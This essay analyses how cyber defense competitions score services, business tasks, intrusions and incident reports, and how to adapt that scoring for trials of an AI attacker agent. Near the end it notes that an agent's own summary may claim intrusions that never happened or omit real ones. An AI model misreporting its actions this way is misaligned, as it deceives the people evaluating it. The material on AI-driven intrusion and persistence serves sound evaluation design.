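Most of the faults above come from checks that test too little, but a check can also be too strict or too unreliable. A good one has these properties:

- It does what a user does, such as logging in, submitting a form and confirming that the result appears.
- It fails soon after the service breaks, and the team can see the failure.
- It still passes after a sound repair. A check that depends on a default password or an unencrypted login makes students choose between security and points.
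- It allows about as much time as a user would. A shop page that takes 30 seconds to load is broken for most customers, even if the engine is willing to wait a minute.
- It gives the same result in the same conditions. The organisers can vary the timing and the source address, but the standard for a pass should stay fixed.
- It rarely fails when nothing is wrong.

With ten services and 132 checks each, the engine makes 1,320 checks on every team. If 1% of them wrongly fail, a team loses about 13 passes, slightly more than from a one-hour outage of one service. Designers can measure this error rate by running the engine throughout the event against a spare copy of the network that nobody attacks or defends. If the same check fails on the spare copy and on every team's network at the same moment, the engine is probably at fault, and designers can remove that check from everyone's record.

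### Checks by human users

People can notice problems that an automatic check was not programmed to find. A scan could easily miss one problem that ISEAGE describes, in which a user uploads a file and then cannot open it because of a wrong permission. In Iowa State's contests, volunteers fully check every service two to four times during the competition, and their findings count for 20% of the score, the same as the automatic scans. The volunteers follow instructions that the students wrote for the company's users, so a team can also lose points for poor instructions. Volunteers and judges may also ask for the team's backups at any time.

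Visits like these measure whether a service is usable, but two to four of them are too few to estimate uptime. They also take a lot of time. If a full check took 20 minutes, three checks on each of ten teams would take ten volunteer hours. Volunteers should arrive at random times and from the same addresses as other users, or a team could repair its services just before a visit. Having the same person follow the same script for every team also helps, because some people are more patient than others with a slow web page.

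At the end, Iowa State's red team gives each team up to 100 points for security measures that would hold up in a real workplace and up to 100 for rational responses to attacks. It marks teams down for overreactions that no check covers, such as blocking large ranges of addresses or repeatedly cutting off users' sessions. These marks depend on the opinion of the team's opponents, however. In an AI trial, judges with no stake in the result would be better placed to give them than the people who run the agent.

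### Rollbacks and recovery charges

A rollback returns a machine to a saved state, which removes an intruder's programs without anyone having to find them. It also removes everything else that changed since the save, including the students' repairs and the company's new mail and orders. Companies restore machines after an attack too, but they normally try to find out how the attacker got in. A script that rolls a server back every hour skips that step, so the attacker can return by the same route.

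A rollback loses data, but that only hurts a team if the data matter to someone. Iowa State's volunteers deduct usability points from a team if the volunteers' files or messages disappear. A scoring engine can similarly place orders and send mail throughout the event, then check hours later that they are still there.

Most organisers also deduct points for restoring a machine. In the Mid-Atlantic qualifier, students can restart a machine themselves, but only staff can return it to its original state, and they impose a penalty. Iowa State deducts 75 points for each reinstallation. In 2015 NECCDC deducted 5% of the affected service's final score for each restoration, except after a hardware failure. Teams had to give at least 15 minutes' notice and the work could take 30 minutes, so they also failed several service checks.

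In the Northeast's 2026 system, each team has a budget of 1,000 points, and any points it uses count against its service score. A rebuild uses 30 points times a multiplier, and the multipliers follow the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two.

| Rebuild | Multiplier | Cost in points | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 1 | 30 | 60 |
| 3 | 2 | 60 | 120 |
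| 4 | 3 | 90 | 210 |
| 5 | 5 | 150 | 360 |
| 6 | 8 | 240 | 600 |
| 7 | 13 | 390 | 990 |

An eighth rebuild would use 630 points, but only ten remain. A team could therefore rebuild one server every hour for only seven of the 11 hours.

The multiplier counts every request that carries a penalty, including small ones. A password reset has a base penalty of 10 points. If a team asks for two resets first, it loses 20 points for them, but its next five rebuilds move up the sequence, and the total penalty for those rises from 360 points to 930. Students who understand this will save their first requests for the servers they can't repair. Questions carry no penalty if the team explains what it has already tried, so they don't raise the multiplier.

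Whether a rebuild is worth requesting depends on how many points a passed check earns, which the league sets by how critical the service is. If a pass earns five points, a working service earns 60 points an hour. At that rate, the first rebuild earns back the points deducted for it if it saves half an hour of downtime, the fifth if it saves two and a half hours, and the seventh only if it saves six and a half. The team does not recover points for checks missed before the service is restored, and staff do not rebuild servers near the end of the event.

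Rising point penalties for restoring machines work on students because they want to win. Professional defenders hired for an AI trial may not care about points, so they may roll machines back freely. The trial would be more realistic if each restoration took as long as it would at a company and the lost data stayed lost. Recording the time of every restoration would also help show how often the defenders removed the agent by erasing a machine without discovering what it had done.

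Northeast teams also lose 5 points from their budget, with no multiplier, each time one of the random employee log-in checks fails. A team that had already used seven rebuilds would have enough points left for two failures. A team can recover the points if its incident report explains the cause, the red team confirms the attack and the team responded appropriately.

These checks matter because the scoring engine uses only some of the company's accounts. A team could disable all the others, which would leave an intruder with fewer passwords to steal, and still pass every automatic check. But a failed employee check loses the team only 5 points, so disabling the accounts may still be worthwhile. If staff made 20 checks and all of them failed, the team would lose 100 points, less than the penalty for a fifth rebuild. An AI trial should deduct more for locking out staff, since an agent that steals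 passwords gives defenders a strong reason to do it.

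## Setting and grading business tasks

Half of the points come from service checks, which test whether the company's systems work, and half come from injects, which test whether students can do what the company asks of them. Injects take up much of the time that students would otherwise spend looking for intruders, so defenders in a trial without them would have a much easier job.

### How an inject reaches a team

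In the Northeast, senior members of the white team supply the injects and score the answers. An inject may not list everything the sender expects, so students have to work out what to hand in, though they may ask staff for clarification, according to NECCDL's *Northeast Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition 2026 Season Regional Blue Team Packet* (2026).

The Mid-Atlantic qualifier uses a web portal that is separate from the competition network. The first inject, usually called "Welcome", only asks the team to reply, to show the judges that it can connect. Students answer later injects with PDF files. While a task is open, a team can withdraw its answer and send another, up to a limit that the white team sets. The portal shows Central time but the teams work in Eastern time, so a student who forgets this will think every deadline is an hour earlier than it is. NECCDL warns its students that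 the Google Classroom clock may differ from theirs and that uploads can lag. Since late answers earn nothing, it is sensible to finish several minutes early.

Judges in the Northeast score some injects against fixed criteria, so every team can earn full points. They score others by ranking the teams' answers, so a good answer earns less if other teams wrote better ones. Ranking probably suits tasks such as policy documents, where competent answers differ mostly in quality.

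NECCDL gives more points for injects that are complex or take longer, but it does not tell students what each one is worth, so they cannot be sure which they can skip without losing many points. In the Mid-Atlantic, a task may come with some indication of its importance, and its parts can carry separate points, so a half-finished answer may still be worth submitting.

### What organisers ask for

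Few complete injects are public. NCCDC requires injects, score sheets and students' reports to stay in the competition area, and the Mid-Atlantic organisers forbid participants to publish details that are not already on the event's website. The Northeast league, NECCDL, is more open. Its page *NECCDC 2023* links to the source code for that year's competitions and, separately, to the code for inject 13 at the regional.

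The best list of real tasks is in National CyberWatch Center's *Preparing for the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC)*, a guide for new teams that covers events up to 2014. The software has changed since then, but the kinds of task have not changed much:

- Students wrote a company policy on the appropriate use of social networking sites.
- They moved an online shop from one web server to another while keeping it working. Shorter technical tasks included installing Snort, a program that detects intrusions, in less than two hours, and putting new software on the chief executive's computer within 30 minutes.
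- They tested the strength of the passwords on their systems and reported the results. An inventory is a similar task. In *Conquering Goliath as a CCDC Blue Teamer*, a red-team volunteer describes an inject that asks for a network scan and a record of each system's services and versions.
- The captain explained the team's work to a volunteer playing the chief executive, who might be angry.

Some tasks come in stages. A team might first receive a request to set up a name-lookup server for the company's internal use, and later a request to copy records to it from the main one. A team that skipped the first task cannot do the second.

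### One inject from arrival to grade

One task on the guide's list is to open a file-transfer service for two hours, with a given username and password, and then close it. The details, times and points below are invented to show what such a task involves for a team of eight.

At 13:00 a manager writes that a supplier needs to upload product photographs. The team must open the service from 13:30 to 15:30, close it, and send a one-page confirmation by 15:50. The team has a captain, a co-captain who does most of the writing, two Windows administrators, two Linux administrators, one person on the firewall and one on the web applications. Four of the eight work on the inject.

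| Person | Work on the inject | Minutes | Defensive work that waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain | Reads the message, assigns the work, checks and submits the answer | 15 | Watching the service checks and directing repairs |
| Linux administrator | Sets up the service, looks at its log during the two hours, shuts it down | 55 | Reading login records on the Linux servers |
| Firewall administrator | Opens the port, tests it, closes it again | 25 | Looking for unusual connections |
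| Co-captain | Collects screenshots and writes the confirmation | 25 | Writing an incident report |

The inject takes 120 minutes of work in total, although nobody spends more than an hour on it. The Linux and firewall administrators also have to interrupt their other work at 15:30 to close the service, which a team under attack can easily forget to do.

FTP, an older file-transfer protocol, sends passwords unencrypted, so an intruder already inside the network may be able to read them. A careful administrator limits the account to one folder and accepts connections only from the supplier's address. The co-captain can add that an encrypted service would be safer next time.

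Suppose the judges give 40 points if the supplier can upload a file, 20 if the account can reach only its own folder, 25 if the team closes the service on time and 15 for a confirmation that a manager can understand. A judge has to test the service once during the two hours and once afterwards, because the confirmation alone doesn't prove that the port is closed. A team that did everything except close the service would still get 75 points. But the red team could break in through the open service, whose password may already have leaked, and the team could lose more points for the intrusion than the 25 it missed.

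### Communication

Managers need to know what has happened to their business, but students who have spent hours reading logs often don't tell them. The National CyberWatch Center recommends starting a report to the chief executive with a summary of what the team has finished, what it hasn't, how the unfinished work affects the business and what the team will do next.

The chief executive may also ask for a change that would make the network less secure. The captain then has to explain the risk without jargon and offer an alternative that is worth the inconvenience. NECCDL's *Info Session #2* (2026) warned students, "Not everything that anyone asks for is okay to share". A team that answers every message in full could hand over passwords or customer records.

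This part of the competition affects whom teams choose as captain. The guide advises against choosing the strongest technician, since staff can call the captain away for long periods, and mentions that some teams have found good captains in psychology departments. At one event, staff took a captain away to be "decontaminated" after a pretend chemical emergency, and the team lost focus until the captain came back.

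### Changes to the network

Without injects, students could keep restricting the network until almost nothing on it could change. Injects require them to add things, and the guide's list includes remote access for staff, a chat function for the website and new user accounts. Each addition gives an attacker something else to try. Moving a service is also risky, because a team may leave the old server running with all its original weaknesses.

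Injects also expose defences that block too much. One competitor described a long delay when the team could not download a software update that an inject required, because its own firewall was blocking legitimate traffic from inside the network. A service check that only tested the website from outside would not have detected this.

### Attention

*MACCDC 2024* (2024), a Penn State student's account of the Mid-Atlantic qualifier, describes how quickly injects can change a team's plan. The student was supposed to look after the mail servers and Splunk, a program for searching logs, and to lead the response to intrusions. By about 8:15, some 15 minutes into the event, injects were arriving faster than the captain could handle, so the student handed over the other jobs and wrote answers until the competition ended at 14:00.

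That took nearly six hours from the team member who was meant to deal with intruders. Injects were still the team's worst category, but Penn State finished fourth and qualified for the regional, where it came second of ten.

The account doesn't show how much an attacker gains from the distraction, because the red team did little that day and the student found enough evidence for only one incident report. Organisers can also use injects to adjust the difficulty. The student believed the white team had sent more of them to make up for a simpler network than in earlier years.

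### Answers that skip the work

Many injects ask for a document, and a team can produce one without looking at its network. Students can bring a printed policy from an earlier season, copy one from a website that sells compliance templates, or ask a chatbot to write one. Templates are reasonable for headings and layout, but using them for the content too can produce errors, such as an inventory that lists servers the company doesn't have.

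NCCDC's 2026 rules on internet use don't mention chatbots. They limit teams to free resources, which should rule out a paid subscription, but it's unclear whether a free chatbot is acceptable. Judges who try to recognise AI writing by its style will often be wrong, so it is more useful to check whether the details are true.

The simplest remedy is to ask for facts that only exist on the team's own network. The organisers built that network, so they can check an inventory against their own records. Suppose a team correctly lists 18 of its network's 20 machines and adds two that don't exist. If each correct machine earns a point and each invented one loses a point, the team gets 16 of 20. Without the deduction it would get 18, and teams could guess without losing points. Students may have upgraded or renamed machines during play, so judges should compare the answer with a scan made at the deadline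 as well as with the original list.

Judges can check a policy in the same way. If it requires staff to confirm each login with a code from a phone, someone can try to log in without one. A later inject can also require the team to carry out its own policy, which is hard for a team that submitted it without reading it.

For many subjects, organisers can set a practical task instead of asking for a document. For example, they can ask the team to update three named servers and send evidence, rather than write a policy on software updates. A team could switch something on for a screenshot and then switch it off, so the evidence should be collected at more than one time. If an inject asks for a chat function on the website, the scoring engine can test it for the rest of the event. A final inject can ask for the backups made since the first morning.

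Grading documents still requires judgement, so two people should grade each one separately against the same written criteria. If their marks differ by more than an agreed amount, such as 10 points in 100, a third person can decide.

### Injects in a trial with an AI attacker

In a trial, injects are mainly a workload, and the results are easier to compare if every team gets the same tasks at the same times after the start, with the same deadlines and the same help. That help now includes AI writing tools. A chatbot with access to a team's real configuration might write an accurate inventory in minutes, while an administrator on a team without one spends an hour on it. Many working defenders have such tools, so it makes sense to allow them, but the designers should give every team the same ones and test in advance how long the injects take with them.

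Ranking teams against each other works poorly in a trial, because teams may play weeks apart and a team's grade would change whenever a later team wrote a better answer. Fixed criteria avoid this. If several teams receive the same injects on different dates, the designers also need either a rule against publishing details, like the Mid-Atlantic's, or a second set of tasks that testers have found equally demanding.

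A team that ignores tasks that change the network may be safer for it. If one team opens the file-transfer service on time and the AI agent gets in through it, while another team never opens it and keeps the agent out, the second team hasn't defended better. The designers should record when each change went live and when the team reversed it, and report the intrusions that depended on such a change separately. They could also make documents and inspections most of the workload, since these take time but don't create new ways into the network, and include only two or three network changes whose weaknesses they have graded beforehand.

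The timing of injects can also help or hurt an agent by luck. Defenders may miss its most visible step if they are busy with three urgent tasks at the time. Spreading the tasks evenly reduces this effect, but only repeated runs will average it out.

The portal should stay outside the network under attack, as it does in the Mid-Atlantic. Otherwise an agent that controls the company's mail could delete injects, or read them to find out when the defenders will be busy. The agent could still send a false request while posing as a manager, which is a realistic attack. Designers who allow this should tell the defenders that real tasks come only through the portal, or decide in advance how to treat a team that obeys a false request.

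Professional defenders who don't care about points might leave the injects until the attack is over. In the older competitions that the National CyberWatch Center describes, teams lost points for not attempting a task, and the company could "fire" some of their members. A trial could apply milder pressure by having a manager phone about overdue work and ask for the captain.

### What a trial loses without them

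The Northeast's 2023 regional had an Inject 13, so it had at least 13 injects if the staff numbered them in order. If each took two person-hours, like the file-transfer example, 13 injects would take 26 person-hours. A team of eight has 88 person-hours in an 11-hour event, so injects would use about 30% of its time. Tasks vary, though, and the Penn State account suggests that a busy event can take up much more of some people's time.

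Without injects, the defenders would spend those 26 hours reading logs, changing passwords and repairing weaknesses. The AI agent would face more watchful defenders than at most companies, and would probably look less dangerous than it is. The network would also stay as the defenders left it, with no new services or accounts, and the defenders could restrict it more without inconveniencing anybody.

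A designer who lacks the resources to run injects could remove two defenders instead, since 26 hours is a little more than two people's work over 11 hours. This would reproduce the lost labour but not the interruptions, the risky changes or the mistakes people make when they return to a half-finished repair, so I would treat it as a fallback.

### What grading costs

With 13 injects and ten teams, judges have 130 answers to grade. If two people each spend ten minutes on every answer, grading takes a little over 43 hours, enough to keep four people busy without a break for all 11 hours of play. Staff also have to write the injects, try them on a spare network, answer questions about them and play the managers. NECCDL asked each school for at least two moderators at its 2026 qualifier, partly to pass on students' questions.

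Grading can take less work in a trial, because judges don't need to rank how well the defenders write. They need to establish whether each team did the work, when it finished and what it changed. A judge with a short checklist of facts about the network might need three minutes to pass or fail an answer, or six and a half hours for all 130. A second judge can grade a sample to check that the first is consistent. Nobody needs the results overnight, so the judges can work after the event, but someone must test temporary changes while they are live.

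The checklist shouldn't be much shorter than that. If judges accept any document with the right title, defenders will soon notice and submit boilerplate, and the planned workload will disappear.

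## Charging for intrusions and crediting incident reports

The scoring engine can detect a stopped web server, but not a copied customer database. Organisers usually learn of an intrusion from the attackers, who want the points, and sometimes from the students, who may not have noticed it. The penalty for an intrusion and the points a team can win back therefore both depend on written reports and the people who judge them.

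### From intrusion to penalty

A red-team member who breaks into a machine writes a finding, which is a claim for points with evidence attached. If staff accept it, they deduct points from the blue team. At the 2026 Western regional, the attackers filed their findings as tickets, according to Qweary.

A finding should name the machine, the time and the account, and include proof of access, such as the contents of a file that outsiders can't read, so that judges can check it without repeating the attack. In the Mid-Atlantic qualifier, run by the National CyberWatch Center, the red team tries to take specific files from each network and plant others there, so the judges know what to look for.

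According to Tirefire, a website about the competition, red-team scoring depends on the access that the attackers obtain. This makes sense, because an attacker with an ordinary account on one workstation can do much less harm than one who controls Active Directory. But students rarely see how many points they lose for each kind of access. The national rules set no point values for access, and neither the Northeast's 2026 handbook nor the Mid-Atlantic's 2025 packet lists any.

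Iowa State University's contests do publish a point value for intrusions. Their red team captures and plants flags, which are files that prove an attacker could read or change a server's data. Flags make up 20% of the overall score. According to ISEAGE, a team starts with full credit and loses 100 points each time the red team captures or plants a flag. If a team had ten flags and the category held 1,000 points, each loss would be worth 2% of the overall score. Teams also lose flag points for each item of sensitive data the red team takes, such as passwords or financial records.

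Iowa State's rules also stop teams from protecting the flags in ways that no company could use for its own files. Teams may not encrypt or disguise the flags, and a missing flag counts as captured unless the team can prove it is there (ISEAGE). A trial in which an AI agent must steal particular data needs a similar rule, because defenders could otherwise keep the data from the agent by deleting it.

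A flat price is simple, but a flag on a kiosk then costs as much as one on the main database. Designers who prefer to charge by access could use a list like this one, with invented values:

| Finding | Penalty in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary account on one machine | 25 |
| Full control of one machine | 50 |
| Copy of the customer records | 100 |
| Control of the Windows domain | 200 |

The list leaves open how to score overlapping access. An attacker who controls the domain also controls every Windows machine in it. If there are ten, judges who count everything would deduct 700 points, while judges who count only the highest level of access would deduct 200 for the same intrusion. It doesn't matter much which rule the designers choose, but they should write it down before the first finding arrives.

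### The cap in the Northeast

The Northeast Collegiate Cyber Defense League caps red-team penalties at half of the total possible points from services and injects combined. The national rules have no such limit.

Suppose a team can earn 10,000 points, so the cap is 5,000, and each finding deducts 50 points. The last column shows the final score of a team that earned 7,000 points from services and injects.

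| Accepted findings | Penalty without a cap | Penalty with the cap | Final score with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| 101 | 5,050 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| 300 | 15,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 |

Intrusions after the hundredth finding don't count, so an agent that stops there gets the same result as one that makes 300 findings. The result is also the same whether an agent reaches the cap in two hours or needs the whole event.

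The cap is sensible for a student contest. Without it, the team with 300 findings would finish at minus 8,000, and students who expected that would have little reason to keep working. The cap also limits the harm to a team whose attackers are more skilled, or file more reports, than those assigned to its rivals.

The cap is based on the points a team could have earned rather than the points it earned, so a weak team that collected 4,000 points and suffered 100 findings would finish at minus 1,000 unless the organisers stopped scores at zero. Once a team reaches the cap, further intrusions lower its score only if they break a service or disrupt an inject, so the team would do better to ignore the intruders and work on services and injects. Without a running score, most students probably can't plan this way, but professional defenders in a trial could estimate when they had reached the cap.

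NECCDL's published rules also don't specify whether judges apply the cap before or after they credit incident reports. Suppose a team incurs 7,500 points in penalties for 150 findings and earns 1,500 points of credit for good reports. If the judges subtract the credit first, the penalty falls to 6,000 and the cap reduces it to 5,000, the same as if the team had filed no reports. If they apply the cap first, the team loses 3,500. Subtracting the credit first would give the teams with the most intrusions the least reason to explain them.

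In a trial, a cap can still help keep defenders motivated. The designers should apply it only to the score the defenders are playing for, and keep the full list of findings, with times, to measure the agent.

### What an incident report must contain

An NCCDC incident report must describe what happened, discuss what the attack affected and include a plan for putting things right. The description must include the attack's source and destination addresses, a timeline, any cracked passwords, the access the attacker obtained and the damage. A good report can reduce the penalty only for the attack it describes, and the rules give no partial credit for an incomplete report.

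On NECCDL's *NECCDC Incident Response Form*, students enter when they first and last saw the activity they are reporting, which systems, users and records it affected, the signs of intrusion, the root cause, how they responded and what they learned. They also attach evidence such as screenshots. The form has a field for a team number, and white-team staff told students after the 2026 regional to keep identifying information out of their inject answers, so judges need not know which school they are grading.

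An excellent incident report serves both business leaders and technical staff. Hurricane Labs' *NECCDC 2019* (2019), a review by a security company, explains that business leaders want to know whether their company lost money, intellectual property or customer information, while technical staff need to know how the team detected the attack and what it changed to prevent another.

Under the Northeast rules, a team can lose more points for a very poor report than for staying silent, because the judges may add to the red-team penalty. NECCDL therefore tells students to submit only reports they are confident in, and to ask first whether they caused the problem themselves. NECCDL's *Red Team Advice* gives the example of a "bogus incident" in which a team reports the organisers' own service checks as an attack. The rule saves the judges from reading a report on every odd log entry.

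The penalty for a rejected report probably shouldn't deter a careful team. If an intrusion loses a team 50 points, an accepted report recovers 40, and a rejected one loses another 10, then filing gains points on average when the judges accept more than one report in five. The time spent writing reports is likely to be a bigger burden than the risk of a penalty. But some students will still not report intrusions they suspect but can't prove, which matters if a trial uses reports to measure detection.

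In the Mid-Atlantic, by contrast, students must report each red-team incident they detect, and they earn points for doing so. Judges assess the reports for clarity, thoroughness and accuracy, and may give negative scores for frivolous ones. Exploitation and incident response together make up 10–20% of the total score. The Northeast once had a similar arrangement. NECCDL's *2015 NECCDC Team Packet* (2015) gave incident response and red-team activity a combined 20% of the score, although the national rule on reports had the same wording as today.

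If reports earn points, a team that keeps every attacker out may have nothing to report and score lower than a team that suffered three intrusions and described them well. Scorers can avoid this by using each report only to reduce the penalty for the intrusion it describes, so a team can't win back more than it lost.

### One report from detection to credit

NECCDL's *Sample IR Report* describes an attack on a domain controller, the server that runs Active Directory. The attacker gained administrator access on 31 January and installed a program that could restart the server repeatedly. The times, prices and remaining technical details below are invented.

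At 10:42 a red-team member logs in to the domain controller with a password that the students received in their starting packet and haven't changed. He installs the program, saves a screenshot and files a finding. A judge confirms that the program is on the server and deducts 200 points for control of the domain.

At 11:20 the server restarts twice and logins fail across the company. A Windows administrator finds the program. Before deleting it, she takes a few minutes to copy it and export the login records, which makes the report possible.

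The team then removes the program, revokes the stolen credentials and restricts access to the domain, as the team in the sample did. The co-captain writes the report. NECCDL's sample is only the executive summary, so it meets part of the national rule:

| What the rule requires | What the sample summary contains | What the team still has to add |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Administrator access and a malicious program on the domain controller | How the attacker got the password |
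| Addresses and timeline | The date | Source and destination addresses, and the times of the login, the installation and the restarts |
| What it affected | The server's role, the risk to accounts and the interruption of service | Which services and staff lost access, and for how long |
| Plan for putting things right | Password resets for every account, a review of privileged accounts, a check of group policies and more monitoring | Who will do each of these, and by when |

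The judge compares the finished report with the red team's finding. If the machine, the time, the account and the method match, and the repair would keep the attacker out, the judge might return 150 of the 200 points. If the team submits only the summary, it gets nothing back. If it blames the scoring engine for the restarts, it might lose another 25 points.

A judge should check the repair most closely. The team in the sample concludes that it has contained the incident, although it has not yet reset all the domain's passwords. The Northeast red team gets a copy of the team packet, so students should assume the attackers know every password in it. The red team also warns that removing one of its programs is not enough, because the program may have recorded the machine's password as someone typed it.

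In the 2026 national final, for example, Qweary took over the Windows domain and forged a credential that works until administrators reset the password of one special account twice. The students' activity forced him to forge it again several times on the first day, but they never completed the second reset, and on the second day the credential worked again. If the students had reported on the first evening that they had contained the attack, they would have been wrong, but a judge who had only their report and the red team's finding might have given them full credit.

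A correct report can also miss the larger intrusion. At the Western regional, the AI-run defence printed a letter to the red team claiming to have found several backdoors, including an account called svc_backup. That account was real, but Qweary had planted it as a decoy for his other ways in. The letter also gave an address for the red team's control server that he says was wrong. Because the national rules credit each report only against the attack it describes, reporting the decoy wouldn't cancel the penalty for the rest.

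In Iowa State's contests, the red team decides how many of a lost flag's 100 points to return, up to 50, based on how well the students show they understand the attack. In an AI trial, the people who run the agent should supply only the facts about the attack, and independent judges should award this credit too.

### How AI changed the count in 2026

Qweary's own accounts of his two events appear to contain the only published counts of findings. Before he built Swarnam, he was lucky to get 5–10 findings in a whole event. At the Western regional in March, he filed more than 30 on the first day. The gold team lead then told the red team to submit findings after day one only if they were new, creative or particularly damaging.

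Much of this increase is probably due to the agents, but several other things had changed. Qweary had gained most of a season's experience, the network was larger, and experienced colleagues were working beside him. Red-team members at that event could attack all nine defending teams, so 30 findings is a little over three per team. He might have used a handful of methods and repeated each one on several identical networks. He doesn't say how many findings the judges accepted or how many points they were worth. Four of the eight student volunteers on the red team used Swarnam, and comparing the two groups' findings would have been fairer. He calls the difference between users and non-users "immense" but gives no numbers.

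At the national final in April, two to four attackers concentrated on each blue team. Qweary's group of four had more than 2,500 points in accepted findings against the team that finished sixth, which had fewer than 1,000 points from scored services. These totals can't be compared directly, because they may not use the same scale and the second leaves out injects and any credit for incident reports. Qweary considered the red-team total about average for the event, and he called these students the best blue team he had ever faced. When the red team set off malware on every network, they were the only team that stayed up.

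These figures show three weaknesses in counting findings, the most obvious being that the total rewards repetition. By the end of the national final, Swarnam's log listed 44 ways of getting back in, spread over 13 machines on one network. If a finding were worth 50 points, a value invented for illustration, the penalty would be 2,200 points if judges counted every entry, 650 if they counted each machine once and 50 if they counted the network once. A human attacker might not bother to install and document 44 ways in, but an agent can do so with little effort, so a point value that worked well for human attackers can greatly exaggerate an agent's success.

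The count also depends on how many findings the judges can read. If ten attackers each filed 30 findings in a day and a judge spent five minutes on each, checking them would take 25 hours. Restricting submissions, as the Western organisers did, is reasonable, but it means the two days' counts can't be compared. An intrusion that lost a team points on Friday might have lost it none on Saturday, and a drop in findings on the second day might only mean that the attackers had stopped reporting the ordinary ones. Trial designers should settle the reporting rules beforehand and test them with a large number of findings.

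The score also measures record-keeping along with success, for both attackers and defenders. Qweary writes that Swarnam helped him most by keeping him organised, since it recorded every machine and every way back in. An attacker who loses track of which machines he controls can't file findings on them, so some of the increase from 5–10 to more than 30 may reflect better notes. Chmiel, who competed as a defender in the Northeast in 2026, writes that "The IR points come from documentation" and so advises students to open a folder for screenshots before they touch anything.

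Suppose two blue teams each suffer 20 intrusions, with a 50-point penalty for each. One team writes 15 good incident reports and recovers 40 points for each, so it loses 400 points. The other has nobody free to write reports and loses all 1,000. If a trial reported only the net penalty, the AI attacker would look two and a half times as successful against the second team, even though it broke into both equally often.

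Designers can avoid most of this by keeping separate records of what the agent did, which findings the judges accepted and what credit the defenders earned. The record of the agent's actions should come from logs of the network and of its commands, not from its own summary, because an agent may claim an intrusion that never happened or omit one that did. Judges can then group the entries that came from the same step and charge for that step once. This is slower than counting tickets, but judges can do it after the event, when nobody is waiting for a score.

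## Weighting the parts into one score

Before an event, the organizers decide how much services, injects and intrusions each count towards a team's total, and these weights can change who wins. If a trial reports only the defenders' totals, the weights can also change how dangerous an AI attacker looks.

### Published weights

NCCDC sets no weights in its national rules, so each event chooses its own, and few seem to publish them. NECCDL publishes exact weights for the Northeast. For the 2025 Mid-Atlantic qualifier, the National CyberWatch Center gave students only ranges and let its staff decide the exact weights.

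Two contests outside CCDC, Iowa State University's and CyberForce, divide the points more finely. ISEAGE's scoring guide gives the weights for Iowa State's contest. The CyberForce figures for 2025 come from the Department of Energy's *Overview, Rules, & Scoring* (2025), and those for 2018 come from its *Blue Team Rules and Scoring* (2018).

| Competition | Year | Services | Business tasks and documents | Intrusions and reports on them | Other |
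|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast CCDC | 2026 | 50% | 50% | Up to 50% subtracted | None |
| Mid-Atlantic CCDC qualifier | 2025 | 35–50% | 35–50% | 10–20% | None |
| Iowa State | Undated guide | 40% (scans 20%, checks by users 20%) | 25% (user requests 15%, documentation 10%) | 25% (flags 20%, intrusion reports 5%) | 10% (red team's evaluation) |
| CyberForce | 2018 | 45% (uptime 30%, checks by users 15%) | 16% (documentation) | 34% (red team 30%, intrusion reports 4%) | 5% (creativity) |
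| CyberForce | 2025 | 35% (uptime 20%, checks by users 15%) | 40% (video and documentation 25%, anomalies 15%) | 25% | None |

Iowa State and CyberForce both have a category called anomalies, but the tasks differ. At Iowa State they are requests from users, much like injects. CyberForce's 2025 anomalies were closer to CTF puzzles. Students received them as password-protected files on a USB stick, and the recommended software included tools for cracking passwords and finding data hidden in images.

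The weight on intrusions limits how much an attacker can affect the score without breaking a service. If an AI agent steals everything it can but leaves every service running, a team could lose half of the possible points in the Northeast, a quarter in CyberForce 2025 and no more than a fifth in the Mid-Atlantic qualifier. A reader who saw only the totals might think the Northeast team had faced a much stronger agent.

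The CyberForce red team could not affect a quarter of the score, because students finished the work for it before the attack. Their video was due by 3 November 2025 and their security documentation by 10 November, with a few days' grace for late work, and the red team didn't attack until 15 November.

### Two teams under different weights

In this invented example, services and injects are worth 5,000 points each, and a team can lose up to 5,000 points to intrusions, as in the Northeast.

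| | Services | Injects | Lost to intrusions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 4,500 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 5,000 |
| Team B | 3,500 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 5,500 |

Team B wins by 500 points, although its services were down more and it lost more to intrusions. Without injects, team A would lead 3,000 to 1,500. A judge asked which team defended its network better would probably choose A.

To see which weights reverse the order, write *s*, *i* and *r* for the percentages of the score that go to services, business tasks and intrusions. Team A earned 90% of the service points and 40% of the inject points, and it kept 70% of the points that it could have lost to intrusions. Team B's figures are 70%, 80% and 60%. On a scale of 100, A's lead over B is

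0.2*s* − 0.4*i* + 0.1*r*

If the result is negative, B is ahead, so A wins when the services share plus half the intrusions share is more than twice the business tasks share. In the Northeast, the first amount is 50 + 25 = 75 and the second is 2 × 50 = 100, so B wins. If the Northeast kept its penalties but moved points from business tasks to services, A would take the lead once services were worth more than about 58%.

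The next table shows the same two teams' scores under the published weights. It assumes that scores for users' checks track uptime, that scores for documents and anomalies track injects, and that scores for intrusion reports track intrusions. It leaves out the "other" points because nothing in the example determines them.

| Weights | Team A | Team B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast 2026 | 50.0 | 55.0 | B |
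| Northeast, changed to 60% services and 40% injects | 55.0 | 54.0 | A |
| Mid-Atlantic 2025, at 40%, 40% and 20% | 66.0 | 72.0 | B |
| Iowa State | 63.5 | 63.0 | A, with 10 points undecided |
| CyberForce 2018 | 70.7 | 64.7 | A, with 5 points undecided |
| CyberForce 2025 | 65.0 | 71.5 | B |

B wins under any split within the Mid-Atlantic's ranges, so the staff's discretion would affect the result only if the teams were closer. A wins comfortably under CyberForce's 2018 weights, but B does under its 2025 weights. Under Iowa State's weights, the two teams are nearly tied, and the red team's evaluation would decide the result.

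Raising the penalties for intrusions helps A only up to a point. If every Northeast penalty doubled, both teams would finish on 3,500. If every penalty tripled, A would lose 4,500 points, but B's loss would be capped at 5,000, and B would win again by 2,500 to 2,000.

Equal weights also don't give the parts equal influence. Suppose all ten teams at an event earn between 4,250 and 4,750 points for services, but their inject points range from 1,500 to 4,500. Services and injects each make up half of the available points, yet the injects will almost entirely decide the ranking. To know what a total measures, a designer has to look at how much the teams differed on each part as well as at the published percentages.

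### What the balance is for

NECCDL tells students that uptime and injects are equally important. The National CyberWatch Center wants a team to score lower if a technical success harms the business or if a business success creates security weaknesses. ISEAGE lets teams decide whether a user's request is worth the risk, and points out that users sometimes want administrator access.

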